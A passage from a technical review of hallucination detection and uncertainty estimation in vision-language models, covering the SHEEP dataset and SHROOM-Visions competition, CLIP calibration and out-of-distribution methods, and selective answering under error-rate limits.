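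An object detector is designed and trained differently from a VLM, so its errors should overlap less with the VLM's, though none of these papers measures the overlap directly. This expected difference in errors and the detector's bounding boxes, which let a person check the result quickly, are the best remaining reasons to use one.

External checking also takes more computation than most methods that read the model itself. For the bicycle caption above, Woodpecker would need three calls to GPT-3.5, a detector pass, and a BLIP-2 answer for each attribute question. Chen and colleagues list the price of closed models and the delay from the tools among UNIHD's limitations. A 2025 survey by a different group, also Chen and colleagues, still lists reliance on external models and limited efficiency as open problems. A single model trained to mark false passages would need only one pass, but training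 it requires labelled examples.

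## Training a separate model to mark hallucinated passages

A dedicated detector takes the image, the question and the VLM's answer, and marks the false passages in the answer. It doesn't need the VLM's hidden states, and it can cover any kind of error that has labelled examples. Its supporters argue that this is more useful than one uncertainty score for the whole answer, because a reader can correct the marked words and keep the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), a study of text-only models, points out that if researchers assign an answer's score to every passage in it, true and false passages get the same number, so even a perfect answer-level detector cannot rank the passages within one answer.

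### Where the labels come from

The earliest large source of labels for VLMs is M-HalDetect (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024), which contains about 16,000 fine-grained annotations of model responses. Its detector is a fine-tuned InstructBLIP that, according to *ZINA*, sorts text into three classes. *HalLoc* provides word-level labels and a token-level detector. *HalluScope* creates its training labels from a base model's answers. If an answer agrees with the reference answer, the pipeline inserts false passages into it. Otherwise, it marks the false passages already there. It also gives each marked passage a type.

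These datasets all depend on the output of particular VLMs, so a detector may learn how those models write instead of what a false statement looks like. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, trained a simple classifier on short runs of letters and words, without the image, to guess whether an answer came from a person or from one of five VLMs. Depending on the language, its F1 was 0.74 to 0.88 for Qwen3-VL and 0.60 to 0.86 for Gemma 3, but below 0.50 for InternVL3. A detector could use the same patterns to learn which model's answers tend to be false, but this would not help it judge answers from a new model.

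### SHEEP: adding errors that people wrote

To reduce this dependence, Mickus and colleagues built SHEEP, a set of 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The images and questions come from HaloQuest and from VISaGE, which contains photographs of objects with unusual features, such as a three-legged cat. The answers come from three sources:

| Source | Answers | Selection |
|---|---|---|
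| Random | 9,200 | 460 per VLM and language |
| Preselected | 9,200 | Gemma 3 judged all the VLMs' answers, and the researchers chose a more even mix of error types |
| Human-written | 1,600 | People wrote 400 false answers; the other 1,200 are translations that people checked |

Each writer put one type of error into an answer on purpose. Three annotators then marked the false passages in every item, whatever its source, and gave each passage one of five classes:

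- **Invention:** something that is not in the image.
- **Mischaracterization:** something that is in the image but described wrongly.
- **Misreading:** wrong text from a sign or label.
- **Miscounting:** a wrong number of visible items.
- **Other:** any remaining hallucination.

Under the guidelines, a claim that cannot be verified from the image counts as a hallucination, even if it is true, but hedged wording such as "it looks like" is left unmarked.

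Annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. In one French example, a VLM says that a black sheep is grazing. One annotator marked the whole answer, another marked two passages and the third four shorter ones. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) found in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* that 80% to 86% of the characters labelled as hallucinated had been marked by only one of the three annotators.

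Agreement was highest on the human-written answers and lowest on the random ones. Mickus and colleagues treat this as an advantage of human-written errors. It may also mean that the writers' deliberate mistakes are clearer than those VLMs make, in which case the dataset leaves out many of the hard cases.

The researchers also tested whether detectors rank in the same order on human-written errors as on VLM errors. They used ten VLMs of various sizes as judges and compared each judge's F1 on human-written answers with its F1 on each VLM's answers. The correlations were between 0.71 and 0.92, generally higher than the correlations between F1 on two different VLMs' answers. Qwen3-VL was an exception. F1 on its answers correlated more strongly with F1 on Gemma 3's or MiniCPM's answers (0.77 each) than with F1 on human-written ones (0.71).

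The model that generates the answers can also bias a test. As a judge, Gemma 3 rated its own answers as less likely to contain hallucinations than those of other models. Mickus and colleagues adapted HalluShift++, a detector that uses a VLM's internal signals, and ran it on LLaVA-NeXT. Tuning its threshold on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers lowered its F1 by about 0.01 on every source of answers, while tuning on any other source, including the human-written answers, raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.08. The detector started with a weak F1 of about 0.2.

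### The SHROOM-Visions competition

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used data from SHEEP. Teams received about 15,200 labelled answers for training. The hidden test set had about 4,800 answers, including all the human-written ones. Systems were given the image, the question and the answer, but not the name of the model that wrote it. They had to estimate the probability that each character belonged to a hallucination and assign each marked passage to one of the five classes. Twenty-seven teams sent in 623 submissions.

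The organisers scored the submissions character by character. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between the system's marks and the annotators':

IoU = characters that both marked ÷ characters that either marked

The second measure is the Spearman rank correlation between the system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked that character. A labelled version computes this correlation separately for each class and averages the results, so a system also has to predict the right kind of error.

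Suppose an answer has 20 characters. All three annotators mark the same four characters, and one of them marks four more.

| System | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Marks all eight characters with equal confidence | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Marks only the four that everyone marked | 0.50 | 0.79 |

IoU gives a character that one annotator marked the same weight as a character that all three marked. Most marked characters have a mark from only one annotator, so IoU favours detectors that mark more text.

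The table gives the best score in each language, with the correlation of a baseline that marks nothing.

| Language | Correlation | Labelled correlation | IoU | Correlation, marking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.554 | 0.433 | 0.486 | 0.155 |
| French | 0.586 | 0.477 | 0.514 | 0.168 |
| Italian | 0.563 | 0.450 | 0.490 | 0.165 |
| Chinese | 0.608 | 0.504 | 0.534 | 0.255 |

The organisers report that the best systems averaged 0.58 for correlation, 0.46 for labelled correlation and 0.51 for IoU. The TÜRKSAT team ranked first in English on all three measures and in Italian on IoU. Vroom-Vroom, the entry from Ehsan and colleagues, took the other first places.

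An IoU of 0.51 may be better than it looks, because human annotators also disagree about which characters to mark. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared annotators with one another on the English data from the 2025 competition, which covered text-only models. One annotator's marks had an average IoU of 0.46 with all the characters that the others had marked. That data had about eleven annotators per answer instead of three, so the figure is only a rough guide to the best score to expect here. Belikova and Rykov also show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels apply to characters, words, entities or sentences. IoU scores from SHROOM-Visions are therefore not comparable with scores from datasets that label whole words or sentences.

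### How stable the rankings are

Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test set 25,000 times and re-ranked the teams each time. On labelled correlation in English, TÜRKSAT's rank had a 95% interval from first to tenth. Vroom-Vroom, in second place, beat TÜRKSAT in 45% of the resamples. The organisers conclude that small differences on the leaderboard don't show that one system is better than another.

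However, the published intervals seem too wide for a test of this size. The baseline that marks nothing scores either 0 or 1 on each answer, and its average IoU in English is 0.155, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.25. Resampling 1,201 independent answers would give an interval of about 0.13 to 0.18. The organisers may have drawn much smaller samples or resampled groups of related answers. If they drew smaller samples, the rankings would look less stable than they are.

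The rankings also varied with which of the three sources the test answers came from. Rankings on human-written and preselected answers were very similar, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Rankings on human-written and random answers agreed less, with a rank correlation as low as 0.58 for labelled correlation in Chinese.

### How the leading entries work

Most of the strong entries fine-tune an existing VLM, usually with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For example, Athar, Ahsan and Jung (*SKstars at SHROOM-Visions*, 2026) trained 47.5 million parameters of a VLM with about 8.3 billion in 80 minutes.

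Vroom-Vroom combines five judges built on four VLMs:

1. The team fine-tunes four of the judges on different samples of answers in which tags mark each false passage, its class and a confidence of 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The fifth judge gets no fine-tuning but sees six similar labelled examples with each question.
2. Each judge copies the answer and adds its own tags.
3. The software keeps every character that at least two judges marked.
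4. It adds up the judges' confidences for that character and divides by five. The class with the highest total confidence becomes the label.

If two judges mark "red" with confidences of 0.67 and 0.33, the word gets a probability of 0.2. If all five mark it with a confidence of 1, the probability is 1. On held-out answers, the committee's correlation was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than that of the best single judge in each language, a small gain for running five models. Requiring three votes instead of two lowered the average correlation on the official test from 0.573 to 0.537.

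Ehsan and colleagues argue that disagreement among the judges reflects disagreement among people. On average, 0.11 annotators marked each character that no judge marked, and 2.07 marked each character that all five judges marked. Across all characters, the two counts had a moderate rank correlation of 0.39. The team also trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL, but adding them to the committee of judges didn't help because they made many of the same errors.

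TÜRKSAT also started with a committee of VLM judges, which gave each character a probability. It then trained Qwen VLMs to reproduce these probabilities and combined several of the trained models, with a separate threshold for each language.

Fine-tuning didn't always produce useful confidence levels. Athar and colleagues combined a 72-billion-parameter VLM that wasn't trained on the task with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter one. The large model gave a confidence of 1 to 98.8% of the passages it marked, and the small model gave 0.33 to 93.9% of its passages. The team raised the confidence where the two models agreed, but the combined system's correlation was still only 0.364, which ranked 18th in English.

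Naming the kind of error is harder than finding it. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a system that first gave every passage the most common class. Replacing this with a trained classifier raised the labelled correlation from 0.248 to 0.336 and left the plain correlation almost unchanged, at 0.467. Vroom-Vroom's labelled correlation on held-out training answers was 0.45 for misread text and 0.40 for miscounts, but only 0.24 for inventions and 0.21 for mischaracterizations, which together make up 80% to 88% of the errors. Some of this weakness comes from the labels, because people also confuse these two classes. For example, a VLM that calls a van a bus has mischaracterized the van, but one could also say that it has invented a bus.

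### Credit for marking nothing

Harish (2026) submitted a paper about the metrics, *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*, instead of a detector. The credit comes from answers in which neither the annotators nor the system marks anything, because these score 1 on all three measures. The baseline never marks anything, so its score is the share of answers in which annotators marked nothing, which is 0.155 in English and 0.255 in Chinese.

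The organisers' figures give an upper limit on this credit for each entry. In English, it could account for at most 28% of TÜRKSAT's correlation (0.155 of 0.554) but up to 53% for a weak entry such as HalluciNauts (0.155 of 0.294). In Chinese, where annotators left more answers unmarked, the limit for the winner was 42%. "Half" is therefore about right for the weaker entries but too high for the best ones on the full test. It is more accurate for the best entries on the random answers alone, where marking nothing scored 0.296 in English and TÜRKSAT scored 0.492.

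Vázquez and colleagues list this problem among the competition's limitations. Annotators marked nothing in 18.5% of the test answers, while the systems marked nothing in 34.9% on average. On average, therefore, a system marked nothing in at least 16% of the answers although an annotator had found an error. The organisers suggest scoring the decision to mark nothing separately, which would reveal such misses.

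### Detectors that never see the image

Three English entries used only text. L1cache and USP fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model, and HalluciNauts trained a tagger on the answers alone. The table gives the correlation for the three kinds of English test answers.

| Entry | Sees the image | Human-written | Preselected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | yes | 0.646 | 0.522 | 0.492 |
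| Vroom-Vroom | yes | 0.684 | 0.474 | 0.440 |
| L1cache | no | 0.297 | 0.389 | 0.436 |
| USP | no | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.338 |
| HalluciNauts | no | 0.285 | 0.281 | 0.318 |
| Marking nothing | no | 0.013 | 0.162 | 0.296 |

L1cache, which used no images, did about as well as Vroom-Vroom on random answers. Its labelled correlation there was also similar (0.377 against 0.374), though its IoU was lower (0.314 against 0.388). L1cache may have benefited from the credit for blank answers, since it has a separate step that decides whether to leave an answer unmarked, and the title of its paper calls the system "scorer-aware".

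Another explanation is that the errors can be detected from the wording alone. In a collection of photographs chosen for their oddities, "yes" is often the wrong answer to "Does this cat have four legs?", and a text model can learn this without seeing the image. A detector that has learned such patterns will probably fail on ordinary photographs, where "yes" is usually correct.

### Human-written errors and new models

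The results on human-written answers are the strongest evidence for dedicated detectors. These answers appeared only in the test set, so no team could train on them, and annotators found an error in nearly all of them, so a system got almost no credit for marking nothing. TÜRKSAT and Vroom-Vroom both did better on them than on the VLMs' answers, while L1cache did much worse. The detectors that see the image must have learned something about errors that doesn't depend on how a particular VLM writes.

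Results are much less encouraging on random VLM answers, which are closest to what a user would see. The best English entry scored only 0.20 above the baseline that marks nothing. In Chinese, the best entry scored 0.610 and the baseline 0.480.

A team's own test scores can also be misleading. Athar and colleagues measured an IoU of about 0.51 for each of their two models on 50 development answers, but their combined system got 0.315 on the official test. The small development set and their rule for combining the models are more plausible causes of the drop than the human-written answers, which they suggest may explain part of it. Their IoU was higher on the human-written answers (0.394) than on the random ones (0.302). *SpanCalib-VLM*, which describes team SIT's entry, reports an English IoU of 0.39, but the official leaderboard lists 0.255.

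The competition didn't test detectors on answers from a VLM absent from their training data, because the same five VLMs wrote the training answers and the model-written test answers. All five are open models, four with 8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. Larger models may make fewer and subtler mistakes, and human-written errors are only an indirect substitute for such mistakes. A more direct test would be to train the detectors on answers from four of the VLMs and score them on answers from the fifth. SHEEP records which model wrote each answer, so researchers could run this test without collecting new labels.

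## Confidence and unfamiliar images in CLIP-type models

A CLIP-type model can score how well a text fits an image without further training, whereas a dedicated detector needs thousands of labelled answers before it can mark a false passage. Supporters argue that this similarity score is already a measure of confidence if developers scale it correctly. The scores apply to classification, where the model picks one label from a list, and not to free text. They still matter for VLMs because many use a CLIP-type image encoder. Researchers also use these scores to build sets of labels with a bounded error rate and to detect mirages.

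### From similarity to probability

In zero-shot classification, a model sorts images into classes without any training on those classes. Suppose the labels are "sparrow", "husky" and "malamute" (a similar sled dog). The software puts each label into a template, such as "a photo of a sparrow", and compares the image with each phrase. If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and label i, the probability of that label is:

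pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ / τ), summed over all labels j

Here τ is the temperature. If an image's similarities to three labels are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20, the top label gets a probability of 0.9996 at a temperature of 0.01 but only 0.354 at a temperature of 1, barely above the one-in-three chance of a guess. The temperature doesn't change the order of the labels, so it affects calibration but not accuracy. CLIP classifiers normally use 0.01 because the similarities vary so little, typically from around 0.1 for a mismatched image and text to around 0.3 for a matching pair.

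### One temperature for many datasets

In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP needs a new temperature for each task. They kept the usual temperature of 0.01 and added temperature scaling with a single T, fitted on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then used the same T on three other datasets with different prompts. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points.

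| Image encoder | Training pairs | No correction | T from ImageNet | T fitted with labels for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 6.34 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 6.68 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| ViT-H/14 | 2 billion | 3.67 | 2.47 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million | 26.69 | 7.60 | 2.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 million | 26.56 | 6.18 | 3.31 |

The best temperature T was about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, and it hardly changed with the dataset or the prompt. Both values are above 1, so these models were overconfident. With similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, raising T from 1 to 1.55 lowers the top probability from 0.88 to 0.76.

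Levine and colleagues call CLIP miscalibrated, while other papers cite earlier work that found it well calibrated. The disagreement is partly about which models to consider. Models trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs had calibration errors of 3 to 7 points. The two trained on far fewer pairs had errors of about 27 points, but they also used an older kind of encoder.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also reports that CLIP models calibrated on ordinary test images were better calibrated on unusual ones, which was not true of other classifiers. The CLIP result may not extend to models that generate text, because a temperature fitted to a small VLM on clean food photographs made its calibration worse on very dark images.

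### Prompt wording and test-time tuning

The wording of the template also affects calibration. In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tried 80 templates and found that some with similar accuracy had very different calibration errors. For example, "This is a photo of" was well calibrated and "the nearest shape in this image is" was poorly calibrated. With the well-calibrated templates, the text vectors of the labels were more spread out, as measured by their average distance from their centre. Among templates of nearly equal accuracy, the correlation between this distance and ECE averaged −0.70 for one CLIP model and −0.76 for another.

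They used this finding to improve test-time prompt tuning (TPT), an earlier method that replaces the words of the template with adjustable vectors. For each new image, TPT changes these vectors to lower the entropy of the prediction. This needs no labels, but it raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right. Their method, C-TPT, adds a term to the tuning objective that rewards spread among the label vectors. The table gives the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on eleven datasets and four variants of ImageNet with unusual images.

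| Method | Accuracy, eleven datasets | ECE, eleven datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | ECE, ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 63.7% | 4.43 | 57.2% | 5.04 |
| TPT | 65.0% | 11.6 | 59.9% | 12.0 |
| TPT with C-TPT | 64.8% | 5.13 | 59.6% | 5.82 |

C-TPT removes most of the calibration error that TPT adds and keeps most of TPT's gain in accuracy, but the fixed template is still the best calibrated. On satellite images, the ECE was 7.4 with the fixed template, 21.5 with TPT and 13.2 with C-TPT. A single temperature fitted on ImageNet also reduced TPT's calibration error, though usually by less than C-TPT did.

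The reason spread helps is less clear. C-TPT and a similar method, O-TPT, move the labels apart. *D-TPT* (2025) compares them with its own approach, which instead changes how the values inside each label vector are distributed. Both approaches improve calibration, so distance between labels may not fully explain the improvement.

### New classes after prompt tuning

Developers can also tune the prompt once, on a few labelled images per class, and then reuse it. In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) split each of the same eleven datasets into base classes, with 16 tuning images per class, and new classes not used for tuning. Tuned models tended to be underconfident on the base classes and overconfident on the new ones. The table gives the average ECE for CoOp, one of the tuning methods they tested.

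| Correction | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 13.84 |
| Temperature fitted on base classes | 2.57 | 12.95 |
| Temperature fitted on new classes | 13.05 | 7.56 |
| Distance-aware calibration (DAC) | 2.95 | 7.00 |

No single temperature worked for both base and new classes, because the model was underconfident on the base classes and overconfident on the new ones. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the text vectors. Tuning moves the vectors of new classes away from those of the base classes, and the model is more overconfident about classes whose vectors lie farther away.

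Their correction, DAC, needs only the names of the new classes. For the predicted class, it takes the average distance d from its text vector to those of the five nearest base classes, before and after tuning, and multiplies all the similarities by:

γ = exp(−d after tuning) ÷ exp(−d before tuning)

If tuning raises d from 0.5 to 0.8, γ is 0.74. In a choice between two labels whose similarities differ by 0.02, confidence then falls from 0.88 to 0.81.

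The other six tuning methods were less extreme than CoOp. Their average ECEs on new classes ranged from 3.8 to 6.3 before DAC and from 3.6 to 4.8 after it. CoOp's ECE of 7.00 after DAC is still worse than the 4.43 that Yoon and colleagues measured for untuned CLIP, although their figure covers all classes, not just new ones.

### Images that fit none of the labels

Calibration assumes that one of the labels is right. A classifier whose only labels are "sparrow", "husky" and "malamute" will give one of them to a photograph of a tree. With CLIP, researchers call such an image out-of-distribution because none of the labels fits it, even though CLIP's training data probably included many trees.

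Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) proposed maximum concept matching (MCM) in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. MCM scores an image by its highest probability over the labels, computed at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.01, and flags the image as unfamiliar if the score is too low. The made-up similarities below show why the temperature matters.

| Image | Similarities, highest first | Score at 0.01 | Score at 1 |
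|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.9996 | 0.354 |
| Husky | 0.30, 0.295, 0.15 | 0.622 | 0.350 |
| Tree | 0.22, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.997 | 0.348 |

At 0.01, the score depends mostly on the gap between the two best labels. The husky therefore looks less familiar than the tree, because it also resembles a malamute. At 1, the tree gets the lowest score. With K labels, the score at this temperature is approximately:

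score ≈ (1 + highest similarity − average similarity) ÷ K

The score measures how much better the best label matches the image than the average label does. With 1,000 labels it is only slightly above 0.001, so it is no longer the probability that the best label is correct. Developers set the threshold so that most familiar images, for example 95%, score above it.

Ming and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as labels and took unfamiliar images from four other collections. MCM's average AUROC, the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, was 0.908. Using the highest similarity directly as the score gave 0.836. A detector based on image vectors alone gave 0.731, so the text vectors helped. Training a classifier on CLIP's image vectors gave 0.820 with the top probability as the score and 0.923 with a different score computed from the logits, so training can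 do slightly better than MCM.

MCM is much more reliable with a short, specialized list of labels. With the threshold set to keep 95% of familiar images, it accepted 0.08% of unfamiliar images when the labels were car models and 43% when they were the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

### Adding labels that should not match

MCM uses only the labels on the list. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of other words and check whether the image fits those better. Their method, NegLabel, works in three steps:

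1. The software collects nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and measures how similar each word's text vector is to those of the known labels.
2. It keeps the 10,000 words that are least similar to the known labels. These are the negative labels.
3. It computes the share of the total that goes to the known labels, at a temperature of 0.01:

score = Σ exp(sᵢ / τ) over known labels ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ / τ) over known and negative labels

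Suppose the negative labels are "oak" and "sofa". If the tree photograph has similarities of 0.28 and 0.12 to them, its score is about 0.002. If the husky's similarities are 0.15 and 0.14, its score is almost exactly 1. Confusion between "husky" and "malamute" no longer matters, because the formula adds the terms for the two labels together.

The software splits the negative labels into 100 groups and averages the scores, so one accidental match has less effect. The table compares the AUROC of the two methods when both use the same CLIP model and the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

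| Source of unfamiliar images | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 0.946 | 0.995 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.923 | 0.955 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.903 | 0.916 |
| Textures | 0.861 | 0.902 |
| Average | 0.908 | 0.942 |

NegLabel accepted 25.4% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 43.9% for MCM. It takes about a millisecond to check an image. Its AUROC rose from 0.916 with 1,000 negative labels to 0.942 with 10,000, then fell to 0.927 with 50,000. Beyond a certain point, the added words begin to match familiar images.

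NegLabel's second step has a weakness. If "dog" is a known label, the software tends to discard "wolf" as too similar, although wolf images are the kind a dog classifier is most likely to get wrong. In a test that paired similar classes such as dogs and wolves, NegLabel barely improved on MCM (0.989 against 0.986), though MCM left little room for improvement.

Newer work focuses on how to choose the negative labels. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that selection rules like NegLabel's miss relationships in meaning and let in words that fit the known classes. It corrects for this bias and reports better results on several benchmarks. *NegAS* (2026) applies negative labels to object detectors and uses a language model to suggest candidate words. This could help with detectors that mistake a shopping bag for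 a handbag, but only if the list contains words that close to the target.

### Vectors with a spread

An image has many correct captions, and a vague caption fits many images, but CLIP represents each image or caption as a single point. Probabilistic embeddings replace the point with a distribution, which is wider for an ambiguous input. Early versions required training a new model. *ProbVLM* (2023) instead trains a small adapter that predicts a distribution around the vectors of a frozen model. It also uses the resulting uncertainty to choose among several fine-tuned models without labels for the new task.

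Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, avoid training even an adapter. Their method, BayesVLM, treats the weights of the last layer of each encoder as uncertain. It fits a bell curve around the trained values, using 327,000 image-text pairs to estimate how firmly the training data fixed each weight. The uncertain weights make each vector uncertain. If g and h are the average image and text vectors, and V_g and V_h are their total variances, the expected similarity is approximately:

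E[similarity] ≈ (g · h) ÷ [√(|g|² + V_g) × √(|h|² + V_h)]

Suppose g and h have length 1 and the text vectors have no variance. If an image has a variance of 0.2, all its similarities are divided by 1.10. Similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 become 0.274, 0.256 and 0.228, and the top probability falls from 0.88 to 0.85. The variance therefore acts like a temperature that differs from image to image. A further step also uses the variance of the similarity itself to compute the probabilities.

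Averaged over seven datasets, ECE was 6.2 points for plain CLIP, 3.8 with a temperature fitted on ImageNet and 2.3 with BayesVLM. The fitted temperature raised ECE on two of the seven, from 3.9 to 4.7 on food photographs and from 1.5 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. BayesVLM's advantage is modest, since the two methods were about equal on a second measure that heavily penalizes confident errors. BayesVLM adds less than 5% to the running time.

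The formula also helps models trained to produce distributions. It lowered the ECE of one such model, PCME++, on all seven datasets and left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Whether the encoder's uncertainty reaches a VLM's answers

These tests all concern classifiers. A VLM built on CLIP's image encoder never computes the image-text similarity. Its connector receives the patch vectors without variance estimates, so the language model can reflect the encoder's uncertainty only if the vectors themselves encode it.

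*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) comes closest to linking the uncertainty of CLIP-type embeddings to that of a VLM's answers. It fits a statistical model to frozen embeddings to get a variance for each image and question, then uses these variances to make a first estimate of how uncertain the answer should be. It makes a second estimate by sampling several answers from the VLM and measuring how widely their hidden states differ. A Bayesian update combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. In a simplified example, if the first estimate is 0.6 with a variance of 0.04 and the second is 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, the combined estimate is 0.28.

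They report better calibration than competing methods on several sets of visual questions. If the encoder's uncertainty passed fully into the answers, the spread of the answers would already include it, and adding it separately should help little. A gain from adding it would therefore suggest that some of the uncertainty is lost before the VLM answers, but would not show where. The method also doesn't test whether changing the encoder's uncertainty changes what the VLM writes.

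Two other papers measure uncertainty about the image inside the VLM. *Visual Semantic Entropy* found a link between an indefinite representation of the image and varied answers, which suggests that some uncertainty about the image does reach the output. But the paper measured the representation at the final layer, after the language model had processed the visual tokens, so the measurement cannot separate the language model's contribution from the encoder's. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding* (2024) estimates how uncertain each visual token is by converting it into words, much as the logit lens does. It drops different subsets of the most uncertain tokens, which it assumes mislead the model, and combines the resulting predictions.

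The most direct evidence about the encoder comes from the *HALP* probes that use only its output. These probes predicted errors better than chance for every VLM tested, so the encoder's output contains some information about which answers will be wrong. Part of that information may only reflect which kinds of image come with hard questions.

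## Declining to answer, with limits on the error rate

An uncertainty score ranks answers from less to more doubtful, but a score of 0.4 doesn't determine whether a system should show the answer or reply "I don't know". Supporters of selective prediction argue that a ranking is of little use until developers turn it into a rule for when to answer, ideally one that limits how often the answers are wrong. Their usual example is a blind person who asks about a photograph and cannot check the reply. But any such rule also withholds some right answers, and a strict limit on errors can leave the system answering very few questions.

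### Thresholds and the price of an error

The simplest rule is to answer only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Developers use labelled questions to find the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within a limit. Researchers compare methods by their coverage at a fixed risk, such as the largest share of questions a system can answer with at most 1% of the answers wrong.

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) also proposes effective reliability, a score that penalizes errors. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining earns nothing. The score is the average over all questions. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and a threshold limits it to 40 answers, of which 2 are wrong. If c is 1, the model scores 0.40 by answering everything and 0.36 with the threshold. If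 c is 10, those scores become −2.30 and 0.18.

| Rule | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.40 | −2.30 | −29.30 |
| Answer the 40 above the threshold | 0.36 | 0.18 | −1.62 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the 70 it gets right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The threshold is the best of the first three rules only when c, the penalty for an error, is 10. When c is 100, two errors lose more points than 38 right answers gain, so it is better not to answer at all. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × c on average, which is positive only if p is above c / (1 + c). That bound is 0.50 when c is 1, 0.91 when c is 10 and 0.99 when c is 100.

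### How many questions a model can safely answer

Whitehead and colleagues tested four question-answering models, all older than today's VLMs, on 106,000 questions from VQAv2. The table shows the coverage of CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four at 70%, with different confidence scores.

| Confidence score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 6.8% | 34.1% | 54.0% | 82.3% |
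| Top probability, recalibrated | 12.4% | 36.0% | 54.0% | 82.5% |
| Trained selector | 15.7% | 37.9% | 55.8% | 82.7% |
| Perfect selector | 65.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% | 87.5% |

The trained selector is a probe that uses the model's representations of the image, the question and the answer. It more than doubled coverage at 1% risk but made almost no difference at 20%. With selectors that used only the image or only the question, the model could answer at most 0.02% of questions at 1% risk. Even the full selector was 50 points short of a perfect one, which would decline only when the model is wrong.

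With a penalty of 100 per error, CLIP-ViL scored −21.6 when it answered every question and 0.08 when it used the selector and answered 11% of them. The best possible score was 0.70. Whitehead and colleagues manually checked the errors behind the scores at this penalty and found that most were real mistakes, not faulty labels.

A selector learns from a model's mistakes, but a model makes few mistakes on questions it was trained on, so Whitehead and colleagues had to hold out questions for the selector. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) avoids holding out questions by splitting the data into ten parts and training ten models, each on nine parts. Each model's answers on the part it had not seen are marked, and the selector is trained on those marks.

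With the ten-way split, coverage at 1% risk reached 18.4% for CLIP-ViL and 32.9% for a larger model, OFA-Large, compared with 6.5% and 31.5% for an ordinary selector trained on the same questions as the model. The split helped CLIP-ViL, which fits its training questions more closely, much more than OFA-Large.

Dancette and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the test questions with adversarial ones from AdVQA. OFA-Large's coverage at 1% risk fell from 32.9% to 25.4% with the new selector, and from 16.3% to 1.3% when the model's top answer probability was used instead. When two thirds of the questions came from AdVQA, the new selector covered only about 10%, even at 5% risk.

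These coverage figures are optimistic because they use the best threshold for the test questions, which a developer would not know in advance. When Dancette and colleagues fixed the threshold on ordinary questions and set the penalty for a wrong answer at 100, OFA-Large scored 0.19 on ordinary questions and 0.10 on the mixture in which a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA. With top probability as the confidence score, it scored −0.02 on the mixture, slightly worse than never answering.

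### Looking for more evidence before declining

Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, tried to recover right answers that a threshold would withhold. With a 10% limit on errors, BLIP-2 answered only 4% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a set that requires outside knowledge, and withheld 94% of its right answers. Their method, ReCoVERR, looks for supporting evidence in the image:

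1. The VLM answers the question. If its confidence reaches the threshold, the system gives the answer.
2. Otherwise, a language model turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "The floor has two tile colours." An object detector and a captioning model supply some initial facts about the image.
3. GPT-3.5 writes ten related questions, such as one about the colours of the tiles, and the VLM answers them.
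4. The system keeps a reply as evidence if the VLM is confident enough (at least 90% for a 10% limit) and if the reply makes the statement noticeably more or less likely.
5. If the evidence implies the statement with a probability of at least 0.9, the system gives the original answer. If not, it asks more questions, and declines after ten rounds.

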